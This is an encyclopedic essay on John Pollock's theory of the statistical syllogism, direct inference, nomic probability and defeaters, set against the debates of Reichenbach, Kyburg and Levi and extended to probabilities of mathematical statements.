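# Pollock's statistical syllogism, direct inference and projectibility

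## From statistics to a single case: the problem up to 1977

The statistical syllogism and direct inference are forms of reasoning that draw conclusions about one member of a class from statistics about the whole class. Doctors, insurers and weather forecasters rely on them. Neither is deductively valid, since the conclusion can be wrong even when the statistics are right. The American philosopher John Pollock (1940–2009) worked out a detailed theory of when such conclusions are justified and what should make a reasoner withdraw them. Hans Reichenbach, Henry Kyburg and Isaac Levi had already argued over much of the subject, and Pollock's theory is easier to follow after reading their arguments.

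### One patient, two conclusions

In *Epistemology*, Pollock uses the example of a doctor and her patient to separate a fact about a group from a fact about a person. The doctor knows that 60 percent of adult men of Slavic descent are lactose intolerant, and her next patient, Boris, is an adult man of Slavic descent. She can draw two different conclusions from this statistic. She can conclude that Boris is lactose intolerant, which is either true or false, or that the probability of his being lactose intolerant is 0.6. The first inference is a statistical syllogism, and the second is a direct inference.

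A rate of 60 percent only weakly supports the belief that Boris is intolerant. Pollock's version of the statistical syllogism in *Probable Probabilities* requires a rate above one half, and the reason for the belief grows stronger as the rate rises. At 98 percent the doctor would have a good reason to believe that Boris is intolerant, but at 30 percent she would have none. Direct inference has no such threshold, so a rate of 30 percent yields a probability of 0.3 just as a rate of 98 percent yields 0.98. Which conclusion a person wants depends on how they will use it. A doctor who is weighing the cost of a test against the chance that it finds something needs the probability. In another of Pollock's examples, someone who reads in a newspaper that the President is visiting Guatemala usually just believes it, and the belief is justified because reports of that kind in newspapers of that kind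 tend to be true.

The problem involves two kinds of probability. A generic probability relates two properties, here being an adult man of Slavic descent and being lactose intolerant, and is not about any particular man. Pollock writes the probability of a G being an F as prob(F/G), where G is the reference property. (Older authors speak of a reference class, the class of things that have the property.) A singular probability, which he writes PROB(P), is the probability that a particular proposition is true, for example that Boris is lactose intolerant. In his earlier work he called generic probabilities "indefinite" and singular ones "definite". *A Modest Proposal About Chance* illustrates the same distinction with dice. The probability that an arbitrary roll of two fair dice comes up double six has a reference class built into it and does not change from day to day, whereas the probability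 that this roll, today, comes up double six has no explicit reference class and can change over time.

Statistical studies mostly provide generic probabilities, but decisions mostly require singular ones, so anyone who takes generic probabilities as basic needs a theory of direct inference. The theory cannot simply assign the generic probability to the individual case, because the doctor may know other things about Boris, in which case the probability for Boris need not be 0.6.

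### Defeasible reasons

If the doctor learns that Boris drinks a litre of milk every morning and feels fine, she should drop the belief that he is intolerant, and she can do so without doubting the figure for Slavic men or Boris's ancestry. If her argument were deductively valid, she could not rationally give up the conclusion without giving up one of the premises. Her statistic was a defeasible reason, one that justifies a conclusion unless further information defeats it. Pollock's older term was "prima facie reason".

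H. L. A. Hart brought the legal term "defeasible" into philosophy in 1948, and Roderick Chisholm introduced it into the theory of knowledge in 1957. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* presents Pollock's theory as a development of Chisholm's idea, although Pollock thought Wittgenstein was probably the main influence on his early views.

Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* uses an example about swans to show two ways information can defeat a reason. Someone has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells her that not all swans are white. Herbert could be mistaken, but his word is a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny the conclusion of a defeasible inference. Next Simon, whom she knows to be reliable, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. She now has a reason to doubt that Herbert's saying it supports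 its being true, though no reason to doubt that he said it. She also has no new reason to think that all swans are white, because an incompetent man can be right by accident. Simon has given her an undercutting defeater, a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion that isn't a reason to deny the conclusion.

How the arguments bear on one another matters more than the order of events. Simon's remark defeats the argument from Herbert's testimony, which was the only argument against the original induction, so the belief that all swans are white is justified again. A conclusion can lose its justification and later regain it without any change in the evidence that first supported it.

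### Reichenbach and the narrowest class

Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, held that a probability is the limit that a frequency approaches along an infinite sequence. On that view, a single event has no frequency of its own, so its probability must be taken from the frequency in a class it belongs to, and every event belongs to many classes. His example, quoted in the blog post *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014), is a man of forty who has tuberculosis. We could estimate his probability of death from the death rate among men of forty or from the rate among people with tuberculosis. Reichenbach thought the choice was obvious: "We take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics."

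Reichenbach gave the rule its standard statement in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, divides it into two principles about defeasible reasons. The first is that if we know that a certain proportion of a class has some feature, and that an individual belongs to the class, we have a defeasible reason to take that proportion as the probability that the individual has the feature. The second is that this inference is defeated if we know that the individual also belongs to a subclass in which the proportion is different. Thorn's example is Flint, the neighbor's dog. If 5 percent of dogs have fleas, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. If we then learn that Flint is a dachshund and that only 2 percent of dachshunds have fleas, we switch to 0.02. The main attraction of the rule is that by using the narrower class, we take account of more of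 what we know about Flint. Pollock notes that insurers set their rates in roughly this way, and Thorn (2019), in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, still described a version of the rule as widely held.

The rule can fail to give an answer even for Reichenbach's own patient. The best class for him would be men of forty with tuberculosis, but there may be no statistics for that combination, and neither of the two classes that do have statistics contains the other. In Thorn's numerical example of the same problem, 60 percent of small-breed dogs and 40 percent of boarhounds live to be twelve. Flint is a dachshund and so belongs to both classes, but there are no statistics for dachshunds. His probability of reaching twelve is 0.6 based on one class and 0.4 based on the other.

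The two rates do not even narrow down the rate among dogs in both classes. Suppose 600 of 1,000 small-breed dogs and 200 of 500 boarhounds reach twelve, and 100 dogs belong to both groups. If all 100 shared dogs reach twelve, then 500 of the other 900 small-breed dogs and 100 of the other 400 boarhounds do too. If none of the 100 do, the figures are 600 of the 900 and 200 of the 400. Both cases fit the statistics, so the rate in the overlap could be anything from 0 to 100 percent.

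For such cases Reichenbach prescribed making no judgment. This is safe but discards a lot of information. Thorn thinks it reasonable to say at least that Flint's probability lies between 0.4 and 0.6, provided we have no other relevant frequencies. Another of Pollock's examples about Boris shows why the proviso matters. Among people with Boris's symptoms, 60 percent have a certain disease. Of those who test positive on one test, 70 percent have it, and of those who test positive on a second, seemingly unrelated test, 75 percent have it. Boris tests positive on both. Direct inference gives a reason for 0.7 and a conflicting reason for 0.75, but Pollock observes that the right answer seems to be higher than either, and so outside the range between them, because each test separately raised the figure from 60 percent.

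Classes that are too narrow cause a different problem. The narrowest class to which Flint belongs contains only Flint. He either has fleas or does not, so the proportion of flea-ridden dogs in that class is 1 or 0, and we know without examining him that it is not 0.05. Read literally, the principle about subclasses then defeats the inference from the 5 percent rate, and the same argument defeats nearly every direct inference anyone would want to make. Reichenbach presumably required *reliable* statistics to exclude such classes, but his requirement does not specify how much we must know about a class before it counts, or what to do when we know a little.

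### Kyburg's intervals

Kyburg, an American philosopher at the University of Rochester, took up that question in *Probability and the Logic of Rational Belief* (1961) and *The Logical Foundations of Statistical Inference* (1974). Pollock credits the 1974 book with the first attempt to give direct inference firm logical foundations, and he used it as his starting point.

Kyburg used the relative frequencies of features in actual classes instead of objective chances. A reasoner usually knows these frequencies only roughly, so the premise of a direct inference is always that a frequency lies within some interval, and the resulting probability is also an interval. A reasoner who knows that between 20 and 30 percent of a class has a feature assigns a probability of [0.2, 0.3] to a member of the class having it. If the reasoner knows the frequency exactly, the two ends of the interval coincide.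 Probability in this sense depends on a body of knowledge, and two people who know the same things should arrive at the same interval.

Kyburg used intervals to decide when a narrower class should take precedence over a broader one. Leaving aside artificial classes, the narrower class takes precedence unless its interval contains the interval for the broader class. Thorn gives an example in which we know that exactly 25 percent of Californians have a university degree, but know only that the figure for southern Californians is between 10 and 40 percent. The information about southern Californians is vaguer but doesn't conflict with the 25 percent figure, so we may use 0.25 for a particular southern Californian. If the figure for southern Californians were between 30 and 40 percent, the two would conflict and we would use the narrower class. The class that contains only Flint no longer causes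 a problem, because we know only that its proportion lies in [0, 1], which contains every other interval.

Kyburg in effect kept Reichenbach's preference for narrow classes but added an exception for cases in which the narrow class is merely less informative. Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, calls this exception the Strength Rule. The exception is natural, because without something like it we could make hardly any direct inferences, since we nearly always know that an individual belongs to some subclass about which we know next to nothing. Levi attacked this rule.

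### Levi's two objections

Levi published his criticism of Kyburg in *Direct Inference* (1977). In his example, we know that 90 percent of Swedes are Protestants and that Petersen is a Swede who lives in Malmö. We also know that the proportion of Protestants among the Swedes of Malmö is 85, 91 or 95 percent, but not which. Under the Strength Rule, we use the exact figure for Sweden instead of the vague figure for Malmö, so the probability that Petersen is a Protestant is 0.9.

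Levi then asked what Kyburg's rule yields when we learn a little more, and Seidenfeld sets out the results. If we learn that the Malmö figure is 85, 91 or 95 percent, the probability becomes 0.85, 0.91 or 0.95 respectively. If we learn only that it is either 85 or 91 percent, the national figure still falls between the two, so the probability stays at 0.9. The same happens if we learn only that it is either 85 or 95 percent.

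No single assignment of probabilities can produce all these numbers. Suppose that before learning anything more we gave some probability to each of the three Malmö figures. The probability that Petersen is a Protestant must then be an average of 0.85, 0.91 and 0.95, weighted by how likely each figure is. For 0.85 and 0.91 to average 0.9, 0.91 must be five times as likely as 0.85. For 0.85 and 0.95 to average 0.9, they must be equally likely. The weights are therefore 1, 5 and 1, and the average of all three is about 0.907, whereas Kyburg's rule gives 0.9. Even this small gap means that someone who follows the rule cannot be revising probabilities by conditionalization, the Bayesian principle that after learning a fact, the new probability of a proposition should equal its old probability conditional on that fact.

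A later example of Levi's, in *Indeterminate Probability and Change of View* (2002), makes the conflict much harder to dismiss. Urn C holds 90 black balls and 10 white, and urn D holds 10 black and 90 white. Smith, blindfolded, draws a ball from one of them with no idea which. A black ball from C or a white ball from D is a winner, so the probability of a winner is 0.9 whichever urn it is. Smith then learns that the ball is black. A black ball wins only if it came from C, and since Smith knows nothing about how the urn was chosen, the statistics for draws that turn out black leave the probability of a winner anywhere between 0 and 1. By Kyburg's rule that interval is uninformative and Smith should go back to 0.9. But now that the ball is known to be black, "the ball is a winner" and "the urn was C" are equivalent, so one black ball has taken Smith from complete ignorance about the urn to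 a probability of 0.9 that it was C. Levi called this getting something for nothing. A Bayesian would reach 0.9 only by starting at even odds; starting from a probability of 0.1 for urn C, the same ball would bring her to 0.5.

Levi did not expect this to deter Kyburg, who had already given up the principle that a rational person's beliefs include everything that follows from them, and was willing to give up conditionalization too. Levi's own rule was to always use the narrowest class and accept whatever indeterminacy results. This puts Petersen's probability somewhere between 0.85 and 0.95, but leaves Smith's completely indeterminate. Kyburg's willingness to give up conditionalization for definite answers is understandable, because cases like Smith's are common.

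The other objection concerns the starting point of a direct inference. For Levi, this is the chance of an outcome on a kind of trial. If a coin has a chance of one half of landing heads when flipped by a certain method, and we know that it has just been flipped that way, we should be confident to degree one half that it landed heads. The percentage of Protestants in Sweden is not a chance in this sense. It becomes relevant to Petersen only if we know how he was selected. If the procedure gave every Swede the same chance of being selected, it had a chance of 0.9 of selecting a Protestant. If we met him coming out of a Catholic church, the national figure is of very little use. Boris was not selected at random either, since he probably went to the doctor because something was wrong with his digestion.

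Kyburg (1983), in *Levi, Petersen, and Direct Inference*, accepted that random selection from among Swedes would give Petersen a chance of 0.9 of being a Protestant. But he argued that the principle, applied generally, leads to trivial results, with probabilities confined only to some broad interval like [0, 1]. He also argued that if other considerations can override what we know of chances and frequencies, Levi needs to explain when direct inference is useful. This reply is serious because few of the people and things we reason about were selected at random. If a theory requires random selection, the doctor cannot use it to draw conclusions from statistics about most of her patients.

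We can respect Levi's point without making random selection a premise. Campbell and Franklin (2004) defend this approach in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, in answer to a similar demand about samples. Suppose a barrel holds 100 numbered balls, 99 of them red. Someone who decides to take out ball 85 is not selecting at random, and would get the same ball every time, but she should expect it to be red as long as she has no reason to think that ball 85 is unusual. If a dog fetches the ball instead, and we know that its owner has trained it to avoid red balls, we should lose our confidence that the ball will be red. The mere possibility of such training should not lower our confidence, because the dog might as easily have learned to avoid some other color. On this account, the inference requires that we have no reason to suspect bias, which is a far easier condition to meet than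 knowing that there is none.

In the language of defeasible reasons, Campbell and Franklin treat biased selection as a defeater, whereas Levi treats unbiased selection as part of the evidence needed to make the inference at all. Pollock's statistical syllogism has the same pattern as Campbell and Franklin's account. It has no premise about selection. How a case came to our notice is one more property of the case, and it matters if we know that the rate is lower among cases selected that way.

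Pollock inherited two further problems along with this dispute. In 1955 Nelson Goodman used his invented color "grue" to show that induction supports contradictory predictions unless we restrict the properties it may use, and Kyburg noticed that direct inference has a similar weakness for artificial classes such as "Flint and all the dachshunds that die before twelve". Kyburg's lottery paradox of 1961 concerns the statistical syllogism. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, the syllogism supports the belief, about each ticket, that it will lose, although one of them has to win.

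## Nomic probability, and what a probability says about a fixed computation

Kyburg's statistics describe actual classes, such as the people who live in Sweden. Pollock thought actual frequencies were the wrong starting point. His example is a coin that someone flips once and then destroys. We can sensibly call the coin fair, meaning that the generic probability of a flip landing heads is 0.5, even though the frequency of heads among its actual flips is either 1 or 0. Pollock concludes that generic probabilities must cover possible instances of a property as well as actual ones.

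Even over many flips, the frequency of heads can differ from the probability. A fair coin can land heads 530 times in a thousand, a frequency of 0.53, while the probability is still 0.5. Actual frequencies can also be accidents. Suppose only three people ever sit in a certain chair before it is thrown away, and all three happen to be left-handed. The frequency of left-handers among its sitters is 1, but nothing about the chair would have made a fourth sitter left-handed.

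Others before Pollock based probabilities on possible cases, and he thinks the American philosopher C. S. Peirce may have been the first. In 1922 the statistician R. A. Fisher identified probabilities with ratios in a "hypothetical infinite population" from which the actual data are a random sample. Karl Popper defended a similar view in the 1950s and called the resulting probabilities propensities. Kyburg worked out the first precise version in 1974 and named such views "hypothetical frequency theories", though he did not accept them. The hard part was saying exactly which possible cases count and how to take a proportion of infinitely many.

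### Worlds and objects

Pollock calls his generic probabilities nomic, from the Greek word for law. The nomic probability prob(F/G) is the proportion of physically possible Gs that are F. A physically possible G is a G in some physically possible world. A world is a complete way things could have been, and it is physically possible if it is compatible with all the laws of nature.

Pollock defines a physically possible flea-ridden dog as a pair ⟨w, x⟩, where w is a physically possible world and x is a flea-ridden dog at w. He uses pairs because the same dog, such as Flint the dachshund, has fleas in some of these worlds and none in others. Flint adds a separate pair to the dog pairs for every world in which he is a dog. The probability that a dog has fleas is the proportion of dog pairs in which the dog has fleas. For the destroyed coin, the pairs include flips in worlds where the coin survives,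 and half of them may land heads however the one actual flip landed.

This changes the problem of the narrowest class, which contains only Flint. The property of being Flint has many possible instances, one for each world he lives in, so the nomic probability that he has fleas, given only that he is Flint, need not be 1 or 0.

### Proportions in infinite sets

Pollock assumes that every property the laws allow has infinitely many possible instances. Counting does not give proportions in infinite sets. Every whole number has a double, so the even numbers pair off one to one with all the whole numbers, and a count cannot tell us that half of the whole numbers are even. Pollock therefore assumes a proportion function, ρ(A, B), which gives the proportion of Bs that are As. When B is finite, this is just the number of As among the Bs divided by the number of Bs. For infinite sets he gives no such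 recipe, and instead requires the function to obey certain axioms. Some of these are the standard axioms for conditional probability:

- Every proportion lies between 0 and 1.
- If every Z is an X, then ρ(X, Z) = 1.
- If no Z is both X and Y, then ρ(X or Y, Z) = ρ(X, Z) + ρ(Y, Z).
- ρ(X and Y, Z) = ρ(X, Z) × ρ(Y, X and Z).

The last two apply only if there are some Zs. To illustrate the last, if 40 percent of a town's residents own a car and 10 percent of those owners have a red one, then 4 percent of the residents own a red car.

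Pollock adds four axioms, all theorems when the sets are finite. One of them, Universality, repeats the second rule in the list. The Finite Set Principle lets us replace subsets of a given size with ordered lists. The proportion of N-membered subsets of B that have some feature equals the proportion of lists of N different members of B that form a subset with that feature. In the finite case this holds because all subsets of the same size have the same number of orderings, two for a pair and six for a trio, so each subset appears equally often among the lists.

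Under the Projection Principle, if a proportion falls within a given range in every part, it falls within that range in the whole. If between 20 and 30 percent of the residents of every town smoke, then the resident smokes in 20 to 30 percent of all pairs of a town and one of its residents. Under the Crossproduct Principle, proportions multiply when every member of one set is paired with every member of another. If half of a man's shirts are blue and a third of his trousers are gray, then a sixth of his possible outfits combine a blue shirt with gray trousers.

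Pollock describes these as "a fairly conservative set of assumptions". He had been warier of such axioms in 1990, when he pointed out in *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction* that many strong axioms for proportions look right individually but are inconsistent together. An infinite grid shows how this can happen. Its rows and columns are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a cell is black if its column number is greater than its row number. In each row all but finitely many cells are black, so the proportion of black cells in the row is 1. In each column only finitely many cells are black, so the proportion is 0. If a proportion found in every row must hold for the whole grid, and likewise for columns, then the proportion of black cells in the grid is both 1 and 0.

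The rule about rows and columns holds for finite grids but can fail for infinite ones, so an axiom that is a theorem about finite sets may still fail for infinite sets. The Projection Principle is similar but more restricted. It covers only features that belong to x alone, so it does not apply directly to the grid, where a cell's color depends on its row and column together. In 1990 Pollock thought his derivations from the strongest axioms explained why certain principles of probability are true, but he did not offer them as the reason for believing those principles.

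### Why conditional probability comes first

Pollock takes the conditional probability of P given Q as primitive. Textbooks usually define it as the probability of P and Q together divided by the probability of Q, but a generic probability always relates two properties, so there is no unconditional generic probability to divide by.

His example uses real numbers. The probability that a real number is irrational is plausibly 1, because the irrational numbers infinitely outnumber the rational ones. The same goes for its double, so prob(2x is irrational/x is a real number) = 1. But the double of a rational number is always rational, so prob(2x is irrational/x is a real number and x is rational) = 0. The textbook definition cannot yield this second value, because it requires dividing by the probability that a real number is rational, which is 0. Philosophers sometimes call conditional probabilities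 of this more flexible kind Popper functions, since Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi first studied them.

A nomic probability of 1 therefore allows exceptions, even infinitely many. It can also fall to 0 when we learn one more property of the case. Under the textbook definition, however, a proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability given anything whose probability is above 0.

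### Can anyone know the proportions?

All of this presupposes that there is a correct proportion function over possible worlds and that we can learn something about it. Both assumptions are open to doubt, because many different functions satisfy the axioms and nobody can sample possible worlds.

Pollock postulates only that some proportion function ρ matches prob, because he thinks it unlikely that anyone could pick out the right function without appealing to probability itself. Under the assumptions of his 1990 book, each can be defined in terms of the other, so evidence about prob is also evidence about ρ. This evidence comes from statistical induction, in which we observe how often Gs are F in a sample and infer that prob(F/G) is about the same. For example, someone who sees 503 heads in a thousand flips may conclude that the probability of heads is about 0.5. For a coin that no longer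 exists, the sample has to come from other coins like it.

Pollock also says that the apparatus of possible objects and worlds "need not be taken seriously". He explains nomic probability by its role in reasoning, that is, by how we arrive at its values and what we may infer from them.

This answers the doubt about knowledge better than the doubt about existence. If statistical induction works, we can know roughly how likely a flip is to land heads without surveying any possible worlds. But Pollock derives statistical induction from the statistical syllogism and his calculus of nomic probabilities, and the calculus assumes that proportions satisfy its axioms. Anyone who doubts that such a proportion function exists has no reason yet to trust estimates of its values.

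Physics may offer some independent support. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* argues that no theory, even a deterministic one, can be a basis for prediction without a probability measure over the physically possible trajectories, the histories that the laws allow. Such a measure is close to what Pollock needs. The argument shows that we need some measure, but not that one measure is correct independently of how well it predicts. Pollock may not need the stronger claim, because he explains probability by its role in reasoning. *A Modest Proposal About Chance* lists his 1990 book as an early precursor of work by Barry Loewer and David Albert on chance in physics.

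### The probability of a proposition

Pollock uses the same function to define singular probability. Let K be the conjunction of everything an agent is warranted in believing, meaning everything she would be justified in believing if she could do all the relevant reasoning. Then PROB(P) is the proportion of physically possible worlds where K is true in which P is true as well:

PROB(P) = ρ(worlds where P is true, worlds where K is true).

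For a conditional probability PROB(P/Q), we look only at those K-worlds in which Q is also true.

In Boris's case, everything the doctor is warranted in believing is true in all the K-worlds, which differ on the rest, including whether he can digest milk. When she learns that he drinks a litre of it every morning, she rules out many of these worlds and the proportion changes. A colleague who knows less about Boris may have a different PROB for the same proposition without either of them being mistaken. Pollock calls the result a "mixed physical/epistemic probability". It has the same form as Rudolf Carnap's logical probability, except that Carnap wanted logic to fix ρ, whereas for Pollock ρ depends on contingent facts that we discover by statistics. Pollock also proves that PROB is a special kind of generic probability, and he later uses this result to derive direct inference.

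### A digit of pi

The definition has an odd consequence for mathematics. An example is the question of whether the 10³⁰th decimal digit of pi is a 7. That digit is far beyond any reached by computing the digits in order. The argument that follows is a deduction from Pollock's definitions, not one of his examples.

Let G be the property of being one of the first 10³¹ decimal places of pi, and F the property of holding a 7. A physically possible G is a pair of a world and a place. Since pi has the same digits in every world, the pairs that are F combine every world with the same set of places. By the Crossproduct Principle, the generic probability prob(F/G) is then the share of 7s among those 10³¹ places. Nobody has counted these 7s, but the digits computed so far look random, and statistical induction from them supports a value of about 0.1.

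Direct inference would now suggest that PROB(the digit at place 10³⁰ is a 7) = 0.1. But if that digit is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible world, including every K-world, so PROB is 1. If it is some other digit, PROB is 0. An agent who understands that arithmetic does not vary from world to world can know that PROB is either 0 or 1 without knowing the digit. This gives her a rebutting defeater, a reason to deny that PROB is 0.1. The problem did not arise in the Flint example because Flint has fleas in some worlds and not in others.

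The result is stranger when we compare it with a similar case. Suppose the agent has a sealed envelope containing the number of one of those 10³¹ places, but has no idea which. Her K-worlds differ over what is in the envelope, so the PROB that the digit at the place named in the envelope is a 7 may well be 0.1. She opens the envelope and reads "10³⁰". She has learned nothing that makes a 7 more or less plausible, but PROB has changed from 0.1 to either 0 or 1, and she cannot tell which.

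The statistical syllogism works better here because its conclusion is about the digit, not about a probability. Around nine tenths of the places hold something other than a 7. If the syllogism may use the property "not a 7", this is a defeasible reason to believe that the digit at place 10³⁰ is not a 7. The digit is the same in every world, but that is no reason to think it is a 7, so it does not rebut the conclusion. It does not undercut the inference either, because information about a narrower property defeats the syllogism only if the agent knows that the rate is lower for that property. For the property of being place 10³⁰, she knows only that the rate is 0 or 1.

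Even so, the belief may be defeated. She has equally good reasons to believe that the digit is not a 0, not a 1, and so on through all ten digits, but one of these beliefs must be false. The ten digits form a small lottery, and Pollock holds that conclusions in a lottery defeat one another collectively.

A question with only two answers avoids this complication. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* (2023), the mathematician Timothy Gowers asks whether a particular number is prime. He took five consecutive digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, starting from the 201st, and added the number they form to 1,000,000. About 7 percent of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, and he argues that it is reasonable to give his number a 7 percent probability of being prime until somebody checks. The digits were 06441, and 1,006,441 turned out to be prime. In Pollock's terms,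 the statistic was a good reason to believe that the number was composite, and the check provided a rebutting defeater. A reasoner can go through both steps without assigning a PROB between 0 and 1.

Suppose, however, that before the check someone had offered to sell us, for 20 dollars, a ticket that pays 100 dollars if the number is prime. At a probability of 7 percent the ticket is worth 7 dollars, so we should refuse. If we use PROB, it is worth either 100 dollars or nothing. Worse, if we accept by the statistical syllogism that the number is composite, we can infer that PROB(the number is prime) = 0, and should then be willing to bet against its being prime at any odds. Pollock made PROB depend on what the agent knows because rational decisions require such a probability, but PROB cannot guide decisions about fixed computations. Direct inference was supposed to be the theory of which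 generic probability to use for which decision, so if we ignored PROB and used the 7 percent directly, we would need another such theory.

### Logical omniscience

Pollock made a similar objection to Bayesian epistemology, which uses probabilities to measure how well justified an agent is in believing a proposition. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), he argues that every necessary truth is logically equivalent to "P or not P". The probability calculus gives "P or not P" a probability of 1 and gives equivalent propositions the same probability, so a Bayesian must count everyone as fully justified in believing every theorem of mathematics, including those nobody has thought of. Pollock's *Publications* (2013), an annotated list on his website, includes a paper that objects more broadly that subjective probability makes sense, if at all, only for ideal agents, and is therefore useless for epistemology.

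PROB also gives every necessary truth a value of 1, but Pollock does not use PROB to measure justification. On his theory, a belief is justified by the agent's arguments for it, so someone who has no argument for a theorem is not justified in believing it, even though its PROB is 1. The charge therefore does not apply to his own account of belief, though it does apply to his account of decision, as the bet on Gowers's number shows.

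The philosopher Daniel Garber developed a Bayesian reply in 1983. The calculus requires a probability of 1 only for tautologies, sentences that are true purely because of how "and", "or" and "not" connect their parts. Suppose a language has three simple sentences, A, B and C, and we read C as "A entails B". C is still a simple sentence in the calculus, so an agent may give it any probability even if A does entail B. We then require that B has probability 1 given A and C, so that she can use the entailment once she learns of it. In the same way, she could treat "the digit at place 10³⁰ is a 7" as a simple sentence and give it a probability of 0.1.

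This weakens the demand for omniscience but doesn't remove it, because some tautologies are too complicated for anyone to recognize. Pollock accepts that tautologies are always warranted, even for people who are not yet justified in believing them. A Bayesian could therefore say that probabilities measure warrant, and so justify giving all tautologies a probability of 1. But an agent who had done all the relevant reasoning would presumably have computed the digit of pi as well, so 0.1 could not be her degree of warrant. The reply is most useful if probabilities describe reasoners who have not finished reasoning, and it still requires them to have some omniscience about tautologies.

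Garber's method also allows a probability of 0.1 that the digit is 7, but doesn't favor 0.1 over 0.5. The obvious reason to prefer 0.1 is the share of 7s among the digits of pi, which is a generic probability.

### Gowers on unproved statements

Gowers bases his 7 percent on a share of this kind. His number was fixed from the start, but he chose it arbitrarily. He could just as easily have started at the 130th digit of 2¹²⁰⁰, or used digits of the square root of 2. He regards his choice as one of a class of similar choices, about 7 percent of which produce a prime. If he had used the last five digits of 2¹²⁰⁰, the number would have been even and so not prime, and anyone who noticed this would have stopped using the 7 percent figure.

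He extends the idea to famous conjectures, where the relevant class is harder to see. A number is normal if every sequence of digits occurs in its decimal expansion as often as expected in a random sequence, so that in the long run each digit appears a tenth of the time, each pair of digits a hundredth, and so on. When Gowers wrote in 2023, nobody had proved that pi is normal, or even that its digits are not all 0s and 1s beyond some point, but mathematicians were confident that pi is normal. Gowers argues that any bias in the digits would need a reason, and that nearly all the reasons he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. People had by then computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding one.

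On this account, "pi is almost certainly normal" means that there is probably no reason for pi not to be normal. Since such a reason either exists or does not, Gowers has to explain this "probably" too. He again appeals to a class, saying that only a small share of surprising mathematical statements of a certain kind have an explanation that makes them true.

Such judgments can change with the evidence, but the PROB of a mathematical statement cannot. In 2023 Gowers gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers, at least a 90 percent chance of being true. In November 2026 the Lean and Mathlib communities, whose software lets a computer check every step of a proof, certified a proof of it in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". By Pollock's definition, its PROB had already been 1 for Bernhard Riemann in 1859 and for Gowers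 in 2023. Gowers based his estimate on how unlikely it seemed, given the evidence in 2023, that some hidden reason would make the primes depart from their expected pattern.

The class a person uses depends on what she knows, and a sensible choice can still mislead her. The number e raised to the power π√163 differs from a whole number by less than a million-millionth. Gowers thinks that someone who saw it only as a number built from e, π and a square root could reasonably be confident that it was nowhere near that close. But 163 has a special property in number theory, and knowing of it would have given her some reason to be less sure. Flint's owner is like the person who doesn't know about that property when she knows the flea rate for dogs but has never heard that dachshunds have fewer fleas.

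## The statistical syllogism and subproperty defeat, 1983 to 1990

In *Epistemology and Probability* (1983), Pollock rejected the common philosophical view that a belief is justified exactly when it is probable enough. He called this view the Simple Rule and rejected it because of lotteries, but he still thought that high probabilities sometimes justify beliefs. His clearest case was testimony, which we believe for the same reason we believe the newspaper report about the President. He therefore looked for a limited rule for inferring "this G is F" from "most Gs are F", which would make statistics a source of justified belief alongside perception and memory.

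### The rule and its defeater

Pollock arrived at the statistical syllogism. In the rule's later form, if F is projectible with respect to G and r is above 0.5, then "c is G and prob(F/G) is at least r" is a defeasible reason for "c is F". The higher r is, the stronger the reason. Roughly, F is projectible with respect to G if observing Gs that are F can support the conclusion that all Gs are F. Pollock needs this condition to exclude artificial properties like "grue".

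Any good reason to think that c is not F can rebut the conclusion. Pollock thought the rule otherwise needed only one special principle of defeat, which he called subproperty defeat. The inference fails if c is also H and prob(F/G and H) is lower than prob(F/G). This principle also has a projectibility condition, which he worded differently in different places.

In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Pollock (1986) gives the example of a topology textbook by an eminent topologist. A reader finds a theorem in chapter 5. Theorems in such books are very likely to be true, so she has a strong reason to believe this one. She then reads a review that reports a subtle error early in chapter 5, which affects many of the theorems after it.

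Pollock gives no numbers, but suppose that 98 percent of the theorems in textbooks like this one are true, and that only 70 percent of those that follow an error of this kind are. The reader first infers from the 98 percent figure that the theorem is true. She then learns from the review that it follows such an error, which lowers the probability, so she has to give up that inference. Because 70 percent is still above one half, she can make a new inference from the fuller description, "a theorem in such a textbook that follows an error in its chapter", but this gives her a much weaker reason for the same belief. If the second figure were 40 percent, she would have no statistical reason left to believe the theorem.

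Any drop in the probability defeats the inference, even one from 98 to 97.9 percent. Pollock admits that this might seem unreasonable, but it does little harm, because a reasoner can make the same inference again from 97.9 percent.

Suppose she now learns that her theorem does not depend on the faulty step, and that 99 percent of such theorems are true. She can believe the theorem again, but through a new inference. Her theorem still follows an error, and theorems that do are still less reliable than theorems in general, so the defeater as worded still defeats her first inference. In the swan example, by contrast, Simon's remark about Herbert restored the original induction.

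### Why the defeater undercuts

A counterexample to the theorem would be a rebutting defeater, because it would show that the theorem is false. The review leaves the theorem more likely to be true than false, at 70 percent, but the reader can no longer infer that it is true from its being in the book.

If P is a defeasible reason for Q, Pollock defines an undercutting defeater as any reason to deny the conditional that P would not be true unless Q were true. Before she saw the review, the reader could suppose that the theorem would not be in the book unless it were true. The review gives her reason to think it might be there even if it is false.

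Pollock applies the same idea to perception in *Self-Defeating Arguments* (1991), where learning that red lights may be making a thing look red undercuts the inference that it is red. He also reports that in his work on the theory of knowledge he had found no defeasible reason that only rebutting defeaters could defeat.

Subproperty defeat serves as a requirement of total evidence. We have to base the inference on the most comprehensive facts about the case for which we know the probabilities. This is close to Reichenbach's preference for the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the reader can believe the theorem when she first reads it, without collecting all the evidence, and reconsider if she comes across the review.

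The requirement covers only probabilities that she knows. As with Flint's chance of reaching twelve, she may know the rates for two properties of the theorem but not the rate for their combination. If both known rates are above one half, she has two reasons to believe the theorem and no subproperty defeater for either, even though most theorems with both properties may be false. Pollock did not offer a way to estimate the rate for the combination until his last papers.

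### Differences in wording

The 1986 version of the rule has no minimum of 0.5, and in 1983 Pollock required only a "suitable" value of r. Without a minimum, a rate of 30 percent would be a weak reason to believe that c is F and could also be a stronger reason to believe that c is not F. The later minimum prevents one statistic from supporting both conclusions.

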